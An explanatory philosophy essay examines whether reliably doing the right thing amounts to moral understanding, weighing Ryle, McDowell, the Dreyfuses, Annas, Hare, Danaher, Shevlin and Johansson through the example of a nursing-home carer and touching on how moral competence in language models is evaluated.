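# The equivalence hypothesis: is doing the right thing enough for moral understanding?

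## What does the equivalence hypothesis claim?

The equivalence hypothesis is the claim that an agent which reliably performs morally relevant actions thereby understands morality. It concerns the relation between doing what is right and grasping why it is right. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Morally relevant actions are those that are right or wrong rather than morally neutral. An agent performs them reliably if it consistently does what is right and avoids what is wrong.

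Consider a nursing-home carer who has always treated her patients rightly. She asks before she washes someone. She tells the truth to a man who wants to know how ill he is, and talks about football with his neighbour, who has made it plain that he would rather not hear. When a colleague handles people roughly, she reports him, though she loses a friend over it. Suppose she would go on like this whatever happened on the ward. Does she understand morality? One answer is that she already distinguishes the cases a wise person would, so it is hard to see what is left for her to understand. Another is that it depends on how she does it. She may see that the two men have different wishes and that their wishes matter, or she may look up each case in an enormous manual and follow the entry. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes such a rulebook-follower, who recognises moral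 reasons, gives them weight and acts accordingly, yet does not understand them. If that description is coherent, doing the right thing is not enough for moral understanding.

### The versions of the claim

Much depends on how much right conduct the word "reliably" demands. The conditionals below share the same second half and run from the strongest claim to the weakest:

- If an agent has done one right thing, it understands morality.
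- If an agent has done right on every occasion over a long period, it understands morality.
- If an agent has such a record, and would also have done right in the other situations it might ordinarily have met, it understands morality.
- If an agent has such a record, and would do right in every possible situation, however strange, it understands morality.
- If an agent has such a record, would do right in every possible situation, and also gives the right reasons for what it does, it understands morality.

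The claims run from strongest to weakest, so the most impressive agent comes last. A conditional is stronger when its condition is easier to meet. Anyone who thinks that one right act is enough for understanding must also think that a lifetime of right acts is enough, but the reverse does not follow. The single-act claim is clearly false. A child who gives away a sweet because she dislikes the flavour may have done the right thing, but she has shown nothing about what she understands.

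The equivalence hypothesis is most naturally read as a claim about dispositions, meaning what an agent would do across possible situations, including those that never arise. The carer may just have had an easy ward, where no relative ever offered her money to keep quiet about a bruise. Two carers with identical records can differ in whether they would have taken the money, and "reliably" refers to that difference. But nobody can observe everything an agent would do in those situations. No human being would do right in every possible situation, so a version of the hypothesis that required this would tell us nothing about any actual person. A usable version has to specify a narrower range of situations and fix how many lapses still count as reliable.

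Adding reason-giving to the claim makes it safer, but giving reasons is less separate from conduct than it seems, since answering a question is also something an agent does. The expanded claim is that conduct and reasons together are sufficient for moral understanding, not that anyone who understands morality must be able to explain it. It therefore leaves open whether a carer who acts beautifully but cannot explain why has moral understanding.

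The other large division concerns the link between conduct and understanding:

- Constitutive version: if an agent reliably does right, then its doing so is what its moral understanding consists in.
- Evidential version: if an agent reliably does right, then its conduct is good enough evidence that it understands morality, even if understanding is something further.

Doing the right thing might guarantee moral understanding without being the same thing as moral understanding, just as ice on a pond guarantees that the water got cold.

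The constitutive version is the stronger claim, and one coherent example of an agent that would do right everywhere but understands nothing is enough to refute it. The evidential version can still hold despite such an example, provided that such agents are rare or that we have no reason to suspect we are dealing with one, just as smoke is good evidence of fire even though smoke machines exist. But observers only have a record of what an agent has done, so they must infer the agent's disposition from that record before they can infer understanding from the disposition. The constitutive version therefore implies the evidential one only if a good record is good evidence of a good disposition.

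### Sufficiency and its converse

The hypothesis is that reliable right conduct is sufficient for moral understanding, although the word "equivalence" suggests a claim that holds in both directions. The converse is that an agent which understands morality will act rightly. Plato's Socrates defends something close to it in the *Protagoras*, where he argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse course. Suppose the carer gives a patient the wrong dose, understands why she ought to admit it, and keeps silent because she is afraid. If that can happen, the converse is false, but the hypothesis is unaffected.

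On a strict reading, though, the constitutive version also implies the converse. If moral understanding consists only in reliable right conduct, then a person who often fails to act rightly lacks understanding, however well she can explain her failures. A defender can accept this or say that reliable right conduct is one of several ways to have moral understanding. The second reply is more plausible, but it raises the question of what those ways have in common.

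### Understanding and the concepts around it

Moral understanding is a grasp of why actions are right or wrong. Accounts of it differ; the philosopher Alison Hills, for example, ties it to abilities to follow, give and extend explanations. Someone can have moral knowledge without this understanding. A new carer whose supervisor tells her that it is wrong to talk about patients in front of them as if they weren't there may know that it is wrong before she has any idea why. Philosophers call it moral deference when someone accepts a moral verdict on another person's word without seeing the reasons for it. An agent could do the right thing for years by deferring in this way, so moral knowledge alone might explain a good record. The hypothesis is about moral understanding, which requires more than knowledge.

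Moral awareness is noticing that a situation raises a moral question. Semler treats a similar capacity, sensitivity to ethical considerations, as one part of being responsive to moral reasons. He illustrates it with a man called Aleks, who can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would injure nobody. Recognizing that the bystander matters morally is a separate achievement from counting the injury as a reason against the quick way. Someone might know that causing pain counts against an action and still be poor at reading pain in a face. Good conduct seems to be better evidence of awareness than of understanding, because an agent that regularly missed the moral question would need a lot of luck or help to keep answering it correctly.

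Moral agency is harder to define. Semler describes a moral agent, roughly, as an entity that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler also quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who describes moral agents as those who can "act effectively and competently in moral matters". By that wording, the carer qualifies on her conduct alone. Himma's definition, quoted in the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), is more demanding. It requires a moral agent to have intentional mental states, to be able to choose freely and deliberate about what it ought to do, and to understand moral rules and apply them correctly in standard cases. Because understanding is only one of these requirements, an agent with perfect conduct would not necessarily be a moral agent in Himma's sense, even if the hypothesis were true.

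Responsibility concerns what others may hold an agent to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes a backward-looking use of the term, about who was at fault and who deserves punishment, from a forward-looking use, about what someone has a duty to do. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate responsibility from morality. They propose that an agent is accountable for something morally good or bad if it is the source of it, but that responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Moral worth, a related notion, is the credit an agent earns for a right action, and it depends on why the agent did it.

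Moral status concerns how others may treat a being and has little to do with what that being understands. A newborn, for example, has moral status but no moral understanding.

### Behaviour, function and experience

Behaviourism is a family of views that give observable behaviour priority over inner mental states. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher distinguishes a methodological form from an ontological one. Methodological behaviourists, such as the psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner, thought it bad science to postulate unobservable inner states. Ontological behaviourists, such as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, held that words for mental states are shorthand for sets of behaviours. Ryle's view, applied to moral understanding, is the constitutive version. The methodological form is closer to the evidential version, but the match is loose because a strict methodological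 behaviourist would refuse to infer an inner state from conduct, which a defender of the evidential version is willing to do.

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal role, meaning what brings it about, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to. What the state is made of and how it feels are not part of the definition. Unlike behaviourism, functionalism takes account of the interactions inside the agent. A carer who sees what her patients want and a carer who looks everything up could behave alike in every situation, even though quite different processes connected what they saw to what they did. A functionalist can therefore reject the constitutive version without appealing to feelings or souls.

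Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. Semler distinguishes it from access consciousness, which is only the availability of information for reasoning, memory and other mental processes. Philosophers isolate the difference by imagining a zombie, a functional duplicate of a human being that has no experiences. On the constitutive version, a zombie carer would understand morality as well as anyone. People who think that understanding cruelty requires some feeling for what it does to people will see this as a reason to reject the constitutive version.

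### Other names for similar claims

"Equivalence hypothesis" is a convenient label with no recognised author. Similar claims appear under other names, but most of them are about something other than understanding.

In what Floridi and Sanders call "mind-less morality", morality is a threshold on an agent's observable actions: the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. This standard is severe, but it only judges whether an agent is good or evil. They present it as a way to avoid the question of whether the agent has mental states, so they take no side on whether it understands anything. Danaher writes of "rough performative equivalency", but his conclusion is about moral status. His ethical behaviourism holds that a being's observable behaviour gives sufficient ground for judging what we owe it. Someone could accept either position and still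 reject the equivalence hypothesis.

*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* relies on a similar intuition about tasks in general, not just moral ones. It holds that if two tasks reduce to one another, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing". One task reduces to another when an agent that can do the second has what it needs to do the first. Applied to the carer, the argument would be that anyone who could explain what makes actions right could use the explanations to act rightly. Conversely, if a carer acted rightly in every possible case, one could recover the explanations by changing one feature of a case at a time and watching when her conduct changed. This second step is the weak one, because the experiment would show which features make a difference to what she does, but a list of those features may not amount to grasping why they should make a difference.

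The term "functional morality" comes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, a book on building machines that behave ethically. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their description of a moral agent as one that monitors its own behaviour and adjusts it in light of the harm it might cause and the duties it might neglect. The reviewer approves of setting the criterion below full conscious moral agency. The criterion still requires more than good behaviour, because an agent that avoids harm by accident, or because harm happens to be expensive, does not regulate its behaviour in light of the harm.

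### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The philosopher James Moor made much the same distinction earlier in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, where he hoped for machines that act from ethical principles, not merely according to them.

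The terms "competence" and "performance" come from linguistics, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) points out. Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge on particular occasions. In linguistics, performance tends to fall short of competence, as when a tired speaker garbles a sentence she knows how to form. The worry about morality is instead that performance may exceed competence or occur without it.

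Researchers use "moral competence" in different senses. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which on its own is close to what Haas and colleagues call performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) adopts the distinction between performance and competence but measures a form of competence from behaviour alone, partly by checking that an agent's verdicts stay the same when only the wording of a case changes. Freire and colleagues mention a much stronger sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues' sense is the useful one for the equivalence hypothesis because it distinguishes right conduct from right conduct that has the right basis, without settling whether the agent feels anything.

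Performance and competence remain distinct even when a model's output is very good. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning? (2026)* reports that when leading models listed what a moral analysis of a case should cover, they included 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations on human-written lists and added many more of their own. This is strong evidence against the idea that the models miss what matters in a case. But a list of considerations is also an output, and the paper leaves open the philosophical question of how performance relates to competence. Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it.

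Still, competence and performance can be evidence for each other. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the roadmap's co-authors works, the team expects proof of competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. If competence keeps a model's conduct right in unfamiliar cases, then right conduct in those cases is some evidence of competence, which gives some support to the evidential version of the hypothesis. The strength of that evidence depends on what else could have kept the conduct right.

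Competence may not be enough for understanding either. Semler's rulebook-follower recognises moral reasons and acts on them, so it is hard to deny that she is competent in Haas and colleagues' sense, yet Semler denies that she understands. The carer's manual could list the considerations as well as the verdicts, and she could weigh them exactly as it directs. She would then act on a patient's refusal of treatment without ever having seen why a refusal should count. A defender of the hypothesis has to show either that her conduct would reveal her lack of understanding in some case the manual does not cover, or that seeing why a refusal counts is nothing more than giving it the right weight every time.

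## Is acting well already a way of understanding morality?

The carer who follows the manual seems to lack something that an ordinary good carer has. A defender of the constitutive version can reply that this impression depends on a mistaken assumption that we first understand something in our minds and then merely act on our conclusions. Skills do not seem to work that way. When a cook tastes a sauce, frowns and adds lemon, it is natural to say that we are watching her exercise her understanding of sauces. If being good is something like having a skill, acting well may itself be a way of understanding morality.

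### Intelligence without prior theory

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the view that doing something intelligently means first considering a suitable rule and then acting on it. On this view, a hero must listen to a moral imperative in his head before he swims out to a drowning man. Ryle replies that people often act intelligently without first considering a rule. Witty people cannot give recipes for their jokes, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle extracted the rules of reasoning.

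His main argument is that a regress follows if an act is intelligent only when the agent has first considered, intelligently, what to do. Considering what to do is itself something people do well or badly, so it would be intelligent only if the agent had first considered how to consider, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin. The problem arises both in choosing a rule and in applying it. The hero has to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe, and then see how it applies to this swimmer in this tide. A soldier can endorse every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general. At some point people have to use judgement without a further rule to guide them.

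The usual reply to the regress argument is that knowledge can guide an act without being called to mind. A carer who knows that a patient's left shoulder is bad will lift him from the right without thinking about the shoulder. If moral principles guide people in this way, the regress never starts, because people don't have to consider the principles before acting. This is a good reply, and it allows for a state of knowledge that is distinct from conduct and explains it. But if people don't have to rehearse what they know, it is harder to say how having the knowledge differs from being ready to lift, warn and explain as the carer does.

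Another reply, from cognitive psychology, is that the brain may apply rules that the agent never consults, with the chain ending in steps too simple to need any intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Jerry Fodor, who defended explanations of this kind, admitted that he was in trouble if it was a mistake to give mechanistic answers to Ryle's questions. Ryle thought it was a mistake, because he was asking what we are saying about a person when we call her act intelligent, not what goes on in her brain.

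The regress shows at most that intelligence need not come from prior thinking. Ryle explains what intelligence does consist in by turning to skills, which he treats as dispositions that can be exercised in many different ways. A soldier may hit one bull's-eye by luck, so to find out whether he is a marksman, we check whether he can hit the target again when the wind strengthens, whether his misses get closer, and whether he can advise the man beside him. A drunkard who makes one brilliant chess move fails a similar test, since he would probably not repeat the move or applaud it in another player. Skill also differs from mere habit, in which each performance copies the last, because a skilled person, such as a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, learns as he goes.

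Ryle does not hold that right outputs are enough. A clock keeps good time and a circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but he calls neither intelligent. "To be intelligent is not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them," he writes, and he gives the credit to the people responsible for the clock and the seal. He could likewise credit the manual's author with the understanding. But he cannot say that the carer who follows it lacks something hidden in her mind, so he has to find the difference in what she would do. Perhaps she would follow a misprint, or learn nothing from a case that went badly. If she would do everything the ordinary carer would do, including noticing and correcting mistakes, Ryle has no way to tell the two apart.

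Ryle also holds that doing something and understanding it are different exercises of the same knowledge. A spectator follows a game of chess using the same competence she would use to play it, though she may have less of it than the players. This may not carry over to morality, because knowing how to act may not be the same as grasping why. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules, by noticing which of his moves people allow. The boy misses nothing deeper about why bishops move diagonally, whereas someone who learned to respect a patient's refusal in the same way could miss the reason it matters. Chess strategy is a better comparison than the rules, because a strong move is strong for a reason, and a player can see that reason in the position without putting it into words.

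### Knowing what a situation requires

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that seeing the reason is part of acting well. His example is kindness, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it.
2. She does not do this from blind habit or instinct, as a lioness defends her cubs. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it.
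3. She must therefore be aware of the requirement on each occasion, which means that she has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require.
4. What someone detects through a reliable sensitivity is something she knows.
5. The requirement is her whole reason. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation to move her, her act would not be an exercise of kindness.
6. Her sensitivity therefore fully explains her kind actions.
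7. A virtue is the state that explains the actions in which a person shows it.
8. Kindness is therefore this sensitivity, which is a form of knowledge.

McDowell extends the argument from kindness to virtue in general. Sparing someone's feelings is sometimes wrong because another person has a right at stake. For instance, a patient may be upset to lose the bed by the window when the ward has promised it to someone else. A carer whose kindness never leads her astray must be able to tell when fairness matters more. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity rather than separate ones.

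Even if all of this is correct, it does not follow that reliably doing the right thing is enough for moral understanding. McDowell assumes that the kind person in his argument acts because the situation requires it. Her record alone would not establish this, since a lioness may defend her cubs just as reliably. Anyone who doubts that a particular carer understands morality is doubting whether she acts for that reason, and the argument cannot remove the doubt. Its conclusion is that when someone does act well for that reason, she exercises her understanding in the action itself and does not first need to have it separately.

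McDowell denies that anyone could write down the kind person's knowledge as a set of principles to apply to each case. He argues that however subtle the principles were, applying them mechanically would in some cases strike their own author as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.

McDowell then attacks the assumption that consistent judgement needs a formula behind it. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a man who is told to keep adding 2, continues correctly as far as 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008. Everything the man had said and done until then, including saying "I'm adding 2 each time", was compatible with his going on this way. McDowell thinks we can still be confident about how people will continue a series, but that this confidence rests on shared human responses, such as a common sense of what is similar to what, rather than on detecting a mechanism that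 guarantees the result. He argues that if even arithmetic depends on those responses, ethics is no less rational for depending on them too.

The arithmetic example removes an objection to uncodifiable knowledge, but it does not prove that morality is uncodifiable. McDowell supports that claim mainly by appealing to how implausible it seems that any adult's moral outlook would fit into a code. If he is right, a carer who followed a manual of general principles would eventually go wrong. He has not ruled out a manual that listed every possible case separately, because it would not be a code in his sense, but whoever compiled it would have needed the sensitivity herself.

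For McDowell, moral understanding is more than well-trained responsiveness, because the kind person takes some feature of her situation as a reason. She misses a party to comfort a friend because she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. McDowell observes that someone else might stay with the friend out of the same concern while thinking that it was not the thing to do. The outward act would be the same, but it would not express that person's view of how to live. He also imagines a man who continues a number series correctly past 1000 but feels dissociated from what he is doing, as if habit had taken over from his reason. Something is wrong even though the man's numbers are correct, and McDowell says that what we expect of one another in such cases is "not purely behavioural".

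McDowell's kind person need not be eloquent or have the concept of kindness. She need only think of what she does as "the thing to do". But that thought already involves a concept, and other people can reason with her about whether it is true. Even without proof, they can say "don't you see?", redescribe the case or remind her what a concept is for. Because her sensitivity is conceptual in this way, McDowell's argument supports the equivalence hypothesis less than a behaviourist would want.

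### Experts who do not deliberate

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and Stuart Dreyfus, an engineer, leave even less for the intellect to do. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), they describe how people acquire a skill in five stages. A novice driver changes gear at fixed speeds. An advanced beginner goes by the sound of the engine, which she has learned to recognise from examples. A competent driver chooses a plan and works out which factors bear on it. A proficient driver senses at once that she is taking a bend too fast but still has to decide what to do. An expert's foot lifts off the accelerator without her having to decide. They also report an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

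Dreyfus and Dreyfus give the example of a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks where her friend is, she tells him the truth, and the friend dies. Regret leads her to adopt a better maxim, which allows lies to prevent serious harm, but she sometimes regrets following that one too. With enough experience, she tells the truth or lies as the situation demands, without consulting any maxim. Dreyfus and Dreyfus object to Aristotle's demand that a just person choose just acts for their own sake, because an expert who responds spontaneously may have no such intention. They think we can tell whether someone is courageous only from her spontaneous responses in many different situations. Their view is about as close as the philosophy of skill comes to the pure equivalence hypothesis.

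They make the argument conditional on ethical conduct being a form of expertise like driving or chess. A chess player wins or loses, and a driver makes it round the bend or skids. For ethics, they offer no such independent measure of success. They count a performance as expert if accepted ethical experts would give and approve it, and they say this circle is not vicious. But a carer who trained on a callous ward could meet this standard perfectly, responding at once as her seniors do and feeling regret whenever they disapprove. She would be an expert in the ways of the ward but might understand very little about morality.

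The chess experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. It suggests that a master can play well without deliberating, but a master can often say afterwards why a move was good, so playing without deliberation is not the same as playing without reasons. Van Grunsven makes a related criticism of Hubert Dreyfus's position in his later dispute with McDowell. She agrees with Dreyfus that skilful coping cannot be broken down into detached rules, but objects that he calls it non-conceptual and treats that as if it also meant acting without reasons or self-awareness. The 1991 paper itself includes a role for reasons. When an expert doubts her response to a case, she goes back over how she came to see it that way, looks for details she had ignored and talks to people who see it differently, which is hard to describe as anything but testing reasons.

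### Does a good person have to be able to say why?

Julia Annas also models virtue on practical skill, but she draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Practical Expertise*, Annas (2012) argues that expertise resembles routine only in being direct and effortless, and that it differs in how people develop and exercise it. She explains the difference in a passage from her book *Intelligent Virtue*, quoted by the blogger MacIver (2021). A learner has to understand what she is doing, become able to do it for herself, and improve as she meets new challenges. Annas thinks this happens through "the giving and receiving of reasons", whereas someone can pick up a mere knack without any. In *Ethical expertise and the articulacy requirement*, Tsai discusses the resulting demand that an expert be able to articulate the principles underlying her skill.

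Annas's case is most convincing when applied to teaching. Suppose an apprentice sees an experienced carer lower her voice at one patient's bedside. If the apprentice copies only the lowered voice, she will also use it with the deaf man in the next bed, who may not hear her. She needs to understand that the first patient was ashamed of his illness and did not want the ward to hear about it. The quickest way for her to learn this is for someone to tell her. A carer who cannot give a reason like this may only have picked up a way of behaving.

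Ryle mentions a sailor boy who can tie complicated knots and spot other people's mistakes, though he probably could not describe how to tie them. Tsai reports that the philosopher Matt Stichter, who also treats virtue as a skill, rejects the articulacy requirement. Stichter's *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts* surveys psychological research and criticises both Annas and the Dreyfuses. The research suggests that expert performance is largely automatic and that experts often decide by recognising a situation, which fits badly with requiring them to state principles. It also suggests that people become experts through deliberate practice and by regulating their own performance, so they do not seem to stop reflecting.

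The requirement is also morally troubling. MacIver connects it with Annas's view, as he reports it, that people with Down's syndrome cannot be virtuous. That is hard to accept for the sake of a theory of skill, since a person of few words may be reliably and thoughtfully kind. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, describes a wider dispute between intellectualists, who hold that a virtuous person must be able to account for what she does, and anti-intellectualists, who deny it.

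A more modest requirement would be that the agent can pick out what mattered, even if she cannot state a principle. The carer who lowered her voice might say "he was ashamed", or just nod towards the next bed. McDowell's inarticulate kind person could meet this requirement, and it would still preserve the contrast between a skill and a knack. *Knowing more than we can tell* also proposes a position between Annas and Hubert Dreyfus, based on a kind of perceptual discernment that comes before reflection. Annas's requirement is easier to defend for moral understanding than for virtue. It seems harsh to deny that someone is good because she cannot explain herself, but less harsh to say that she has a weaker grasp of why her actions are right.

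### Conduct as a guide to principles

Metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and what they mean, offers another route to the hypothesis. R. M. Hare opens *The Language of Morals* (1952) by claiming that the surest way to find out a person's moral principles is to study what he does. People profess principles that they ignore in practice, but when they know the relevant facts and have to choose, their choice shows what they really believe. Hare explains this by arguing that the function of moral principles is to guide conduct. According to an obituary quoted in *Extract 4*, a study text on his theory, Hare saw moral judgements as expressing "commitments to action". In his view, if a carer sincerely judges that she ought to report a colleague now, and nothing in her circumstances or psychology prevents her, she will report him.

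The standard objection appeals to the amoralist, who judges correctly but does not care. He can tell you that a remark was cruel and explain why. He agrees that he ought to apologise, but he doesn't, and he feels no conflict about it. If such a person is possible, someone can make a moral judgement without any commitment to act on it. Psychopaths are the usual candidates for real amoralists, though the evidence about them is disputed.

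Hare can reply that the amoralist uses "ought" in inverted commas, to report what other people count as obligatory rather than to make a moral judgement of his own. This may be true of some amoralists, but it looks unconvincing for one who gets new cases right before anybody else has thought about them, because it is hard to see whose opinions he would be reporting.

McDowell has to say that the amoralist does not see quite what the kind person sees. Following Aristotle, he similarly says that a contrary desire clouds weak-willed people's view of what they ought to do. But the amoralist may have no strong contrary desire, and his view may be perfectly clear. In a note, McDowell allows that a person can appreciate what it is like to be inside a way of thinking without being inside it. The amoralist could be an outsider of this kind, in which case he would lack virtue but might still have moral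 understanding.

Like the carer who keeps silent about the wrong dose, he would then count against the strict constitutive reading but not against the hypothesis itself. He would also weaken Hare's inference from what people do to what they judge. If acting on a moral judgement requires a concern that the judgement does not supply, conduct depends on both the judgement and the concern. A caring person with muddled principles might then behave better than an indifferent person with clear ones.

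Hare's claim also falls short of the hypothesis because it concerns which principles a person holds. A carer who defers to her supervisor can hold the right principles without seeing why they are right.

### What each argument would establish

If Ryle is right, the constitutive version is true, provided that reliable conduct includes noticing mistakes, learning from them and judging other people's actions, as well as acting rightly. The Dreyfuses' argument would support a constitutive version that doesn't require the agent to give reasons, but only if ethics has a standard of success beyond the approval of accepted experts. Annas's argument supports, at most, the version in which the agent also gives the right reasons for what she does.

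McDowell's argument, if it succeeds, would show that acting well because the situation requires it is itself a way of understanding morality. To apply this to a particular person, we would first need grounds for thinking that she acts for that reason, and her conduct could only be evidence that she does. In Hare's argument, conduct is only evidence of a person's principles, which she may hold without understanding them.

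## Can we ask for more evidence of understanding than conduct gives?

Nobody can look into the carer's mind and see why she stops when a patient tells her to, so her colleagues have to judge from what she does and what she says about it. Even so, someone who has worked beside her for ten years would be surprised to hear that her understanding of right and wrong was still in question. If his confidence in her is reasonable, conduct can be good enough evidence of moral understanding. It would then seem arbitrary to accept this evidence from her and refuse it from another agent that behaved the same way.

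### The argument from other minds

This reasoning adapts an old puzzle, the problem of other minds. I know my own thoughts directly, so how do I know that anyone else has any? The natural answer is that I go by what other people do and say. Applied to morality, the argument runs:

1. We are justified in believing that many other people understand morality.
2. Our evidence for this is what they do and say.
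3. What someone does and says can therefore be sufficient evidence that she understands morality.
4. If another agent does and says the same things, we have the same evidence about it.
5. We would then be justified in believing that this agent understands morality too.

Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses the puzzle against philosophers who say that a moral agent must have certain internal states. He argues that the requirement is unsound because we cannot establish that other people have those states either.

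The puzzle makes doubts about moral understanding seem more far-fetched than they are. Hardly anyone seriously doubts that other people have minds, but we often doubt that a particular person sees why something is wrong. A supervisor may wonder whether a new carer knows why she has to knock before entering a room. To find out, the supervisor can ask her, or watch what she does when the door is already open. Both methods provide more evidence from conduct, which supports step 2. But the supervisor also knows that the carer is human and grew up among other people, which step 2 leaves out.

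### From moral status to moral understanding

Danaher's ethical behaviourism applies this kind of argument to moral status. It holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly as a being with moral status does, we should give it the same status. Danaher accepts that an animal may ultimately have moral status because it can suffer, but his claim is about evidence. An animal's yelps and flinches are our evidence that it suffers, and a robot that yelped and flinched in the same way would give us the same evidence. For the same reason, he would treat a zombie like any other human being.

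Danaher accepts that behaviour can deceive. Suppose a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg, and the next day you see him jumping up and down. You conclude that he was pretending, but your evidence is more behaviour. Danaher thinks we always expose pretence this way. If the friend had limped everywhere and complained to everyone, you would have no grounds for disbelieving him.

None of this mentions moral understanding. To apply the argument to it, we need to add that moral understanding, like suffering, is a psychological property that we discover through behaviour. Danaher would probably agree. In *What Matters for Moral Status*, his reply to a critic, he says that his strategy works for whatever psychological property turns out to be the basis of moral status. He also uses the same strategy to decide whether an artificial being is a friend or a lover.

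We would also need to add that reliable right conduct is the behaviour that justifies us in crediting people with understanding, which is less plausible. Danaher's principle of comparison requires a match in the patterns of behaviour that support the original judgement. For pain, these include crying out and pulling away, while for moral understanding they include explaining a decision, noticing when a rule has a cruel result and admitting a mistake. A robot that matched the carer only in how it washed and fed people would not match her in these respects. Danaher's argument therefore applies best to the version of the hypothesis in which the agent also gives the right reasons.

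Part of his argument doesn't apply to moral understanding. He argues that because we have to treat other beings somehow, we need a test for moral status that we can actually use. We don't usually have to decide whether an agent understands morality. A hospital has to decide whether to leave a carer alone with patients at night, but it can do that by predicting what she will do. Mistakes also have different consequences. We may waste some consideration on a robot if we wrongly credit it with moral status, but if we wrongly credit an agent with understanding, we may rely on it in a situation its instructions don't cover.

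Danaher's principle also allows two responses when agents behave alike: we can judge them alike, or we can reconsider whether the behaviour was good evidence. A fluent explanation of why promises matter was good evidence of understanding when few people could produce one without understanding it. If a machine can do so, we may have to trust fluency less, including in people who could use such a machine. Danaher replies that any revised standard would also be behavioural. That may be so, but the new standard could still require much more than the old one.

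### Does it matter how the behaviour comes about?

Danaher's critic is the philosopher Henry Shevlin, whose paper *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021) considers several ways of telling whether an artificial system has moral status on account of its psychology. Shevlin finds comparing behaviour the most promising, but proposes a variant he calls cognitive equivalence. On this view, we should credit a system with such status to the extent that it has the cognitive mechanisms found in humans and other animals that already have it. According to Danaher, Shevlin's examples of what to look for include memory of past episodes, emotional states and the ability to represent other minds.

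Shevlin uses a hypothetical deep-sea slug to argue for looking at mechanisms. The slug reacts to injury much as a more complex animal would, but mechanisms in its skin produce the reactions without a central nervous system. Most people would hesitate to say that the slug is in pain. Danaher agrees, but doubts that they should hesitate. He points to people with congenital hydrocephalus, some of whom behave fairly normally although their brains lack structures that most brains have. It would be wrong to deny their moral status because of a brain scan, and he sees no reason to treat the slug differently.

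Danaher also argues that we can't separate evidence about mechanisms from evidence about behaviour, and concludes that "it's behaviour all the way down". Nobody could work out what a brain region does by looking at slices of tissue. Scientists learned what regions do by observing, for instance, that people with damage to a certain region stopped forming long-term memories. They still test working memory by asking people to do things.

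Although we learn what mechanisms indicate by studying conduct, examining a person's mechanisms may still give us evidence that their own conduct doesn't. Doctors learned what a shadow on an X-ray means by following patients who fell ill, and they can now find the disease in someone who still feels well. Similarly, psychologists might learn from many people's behaviour which processes usually accompany moral understanding. They could then examine two carers with identical records and find those processes in only one.

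In practice the two positions are close. Danaher counts patterns of brain activity as behaviour, although he thinks them less reliable than outward behaviour. Shevlin remarks in a note that he and Danaher may hardly disagree if Danaher is willing to restate theories about cognition as predictions about behaviour, but that the name "ethical behaviourism" is then misleading. The difference matters more for the equivalence hypothesis, which claims that right conduct is enough, because a brain scan is not conduct in any ordinary sense. A defender who has to include scans in the evidence has given up that claim. An opponent, in turn, needs an account of which processes go with moral understanding, and a list drawn up for moral status won't provide it.

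Shevlin also worries that someone could build a system to display whatever behaviour the test rewards and little else. Danaher accepts the risk but says it affects every test of a mind. People have beaten lie detectors, for example, by controlling their breathing and clenching their muscles. His remedy is to use varied criteria and keep updating them, which is also good advice for testing moral understanding.

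### Holding an agent responsible without seeing into it

Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, addresses moral understanding more directly. She observes that when we decide whether people are moral agents, we look at their behaviour and listen to their reasons to judge whether they understood the situation. She thinks we should do the same with robots. If a robot passes a Moral Turing Test, in which its moral answers must compare well with a human's, she would hold it morally responsible for what it does.

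Her main argument is that nobody can tell who really understands a moral situation and who only manipulates symbols correctly, a contrast John Searle made famous with his Chinese room. She adds two imaginary cases, one in which someone transfers a human mind into a computer and one in which visiting aliens turn out to be robots. She uses them to make it seem unfair to excuse or exclude someone because of what they are made of.

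But if nobody can tell who understands, passing the test cannot be good evidence of understanding either. The argument then supports only treating people and robots by the same rule, as a matter of fairness. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, read Johansson in roughly this way. On their reading, she allows that moral agency may require beliefs, desires and perhaps even consciousness, but proposes that we view anyone who shows the usual outward signs as if they had them. Similarly, a court might treat a signature as consent without finding out what the signatory was thinking.

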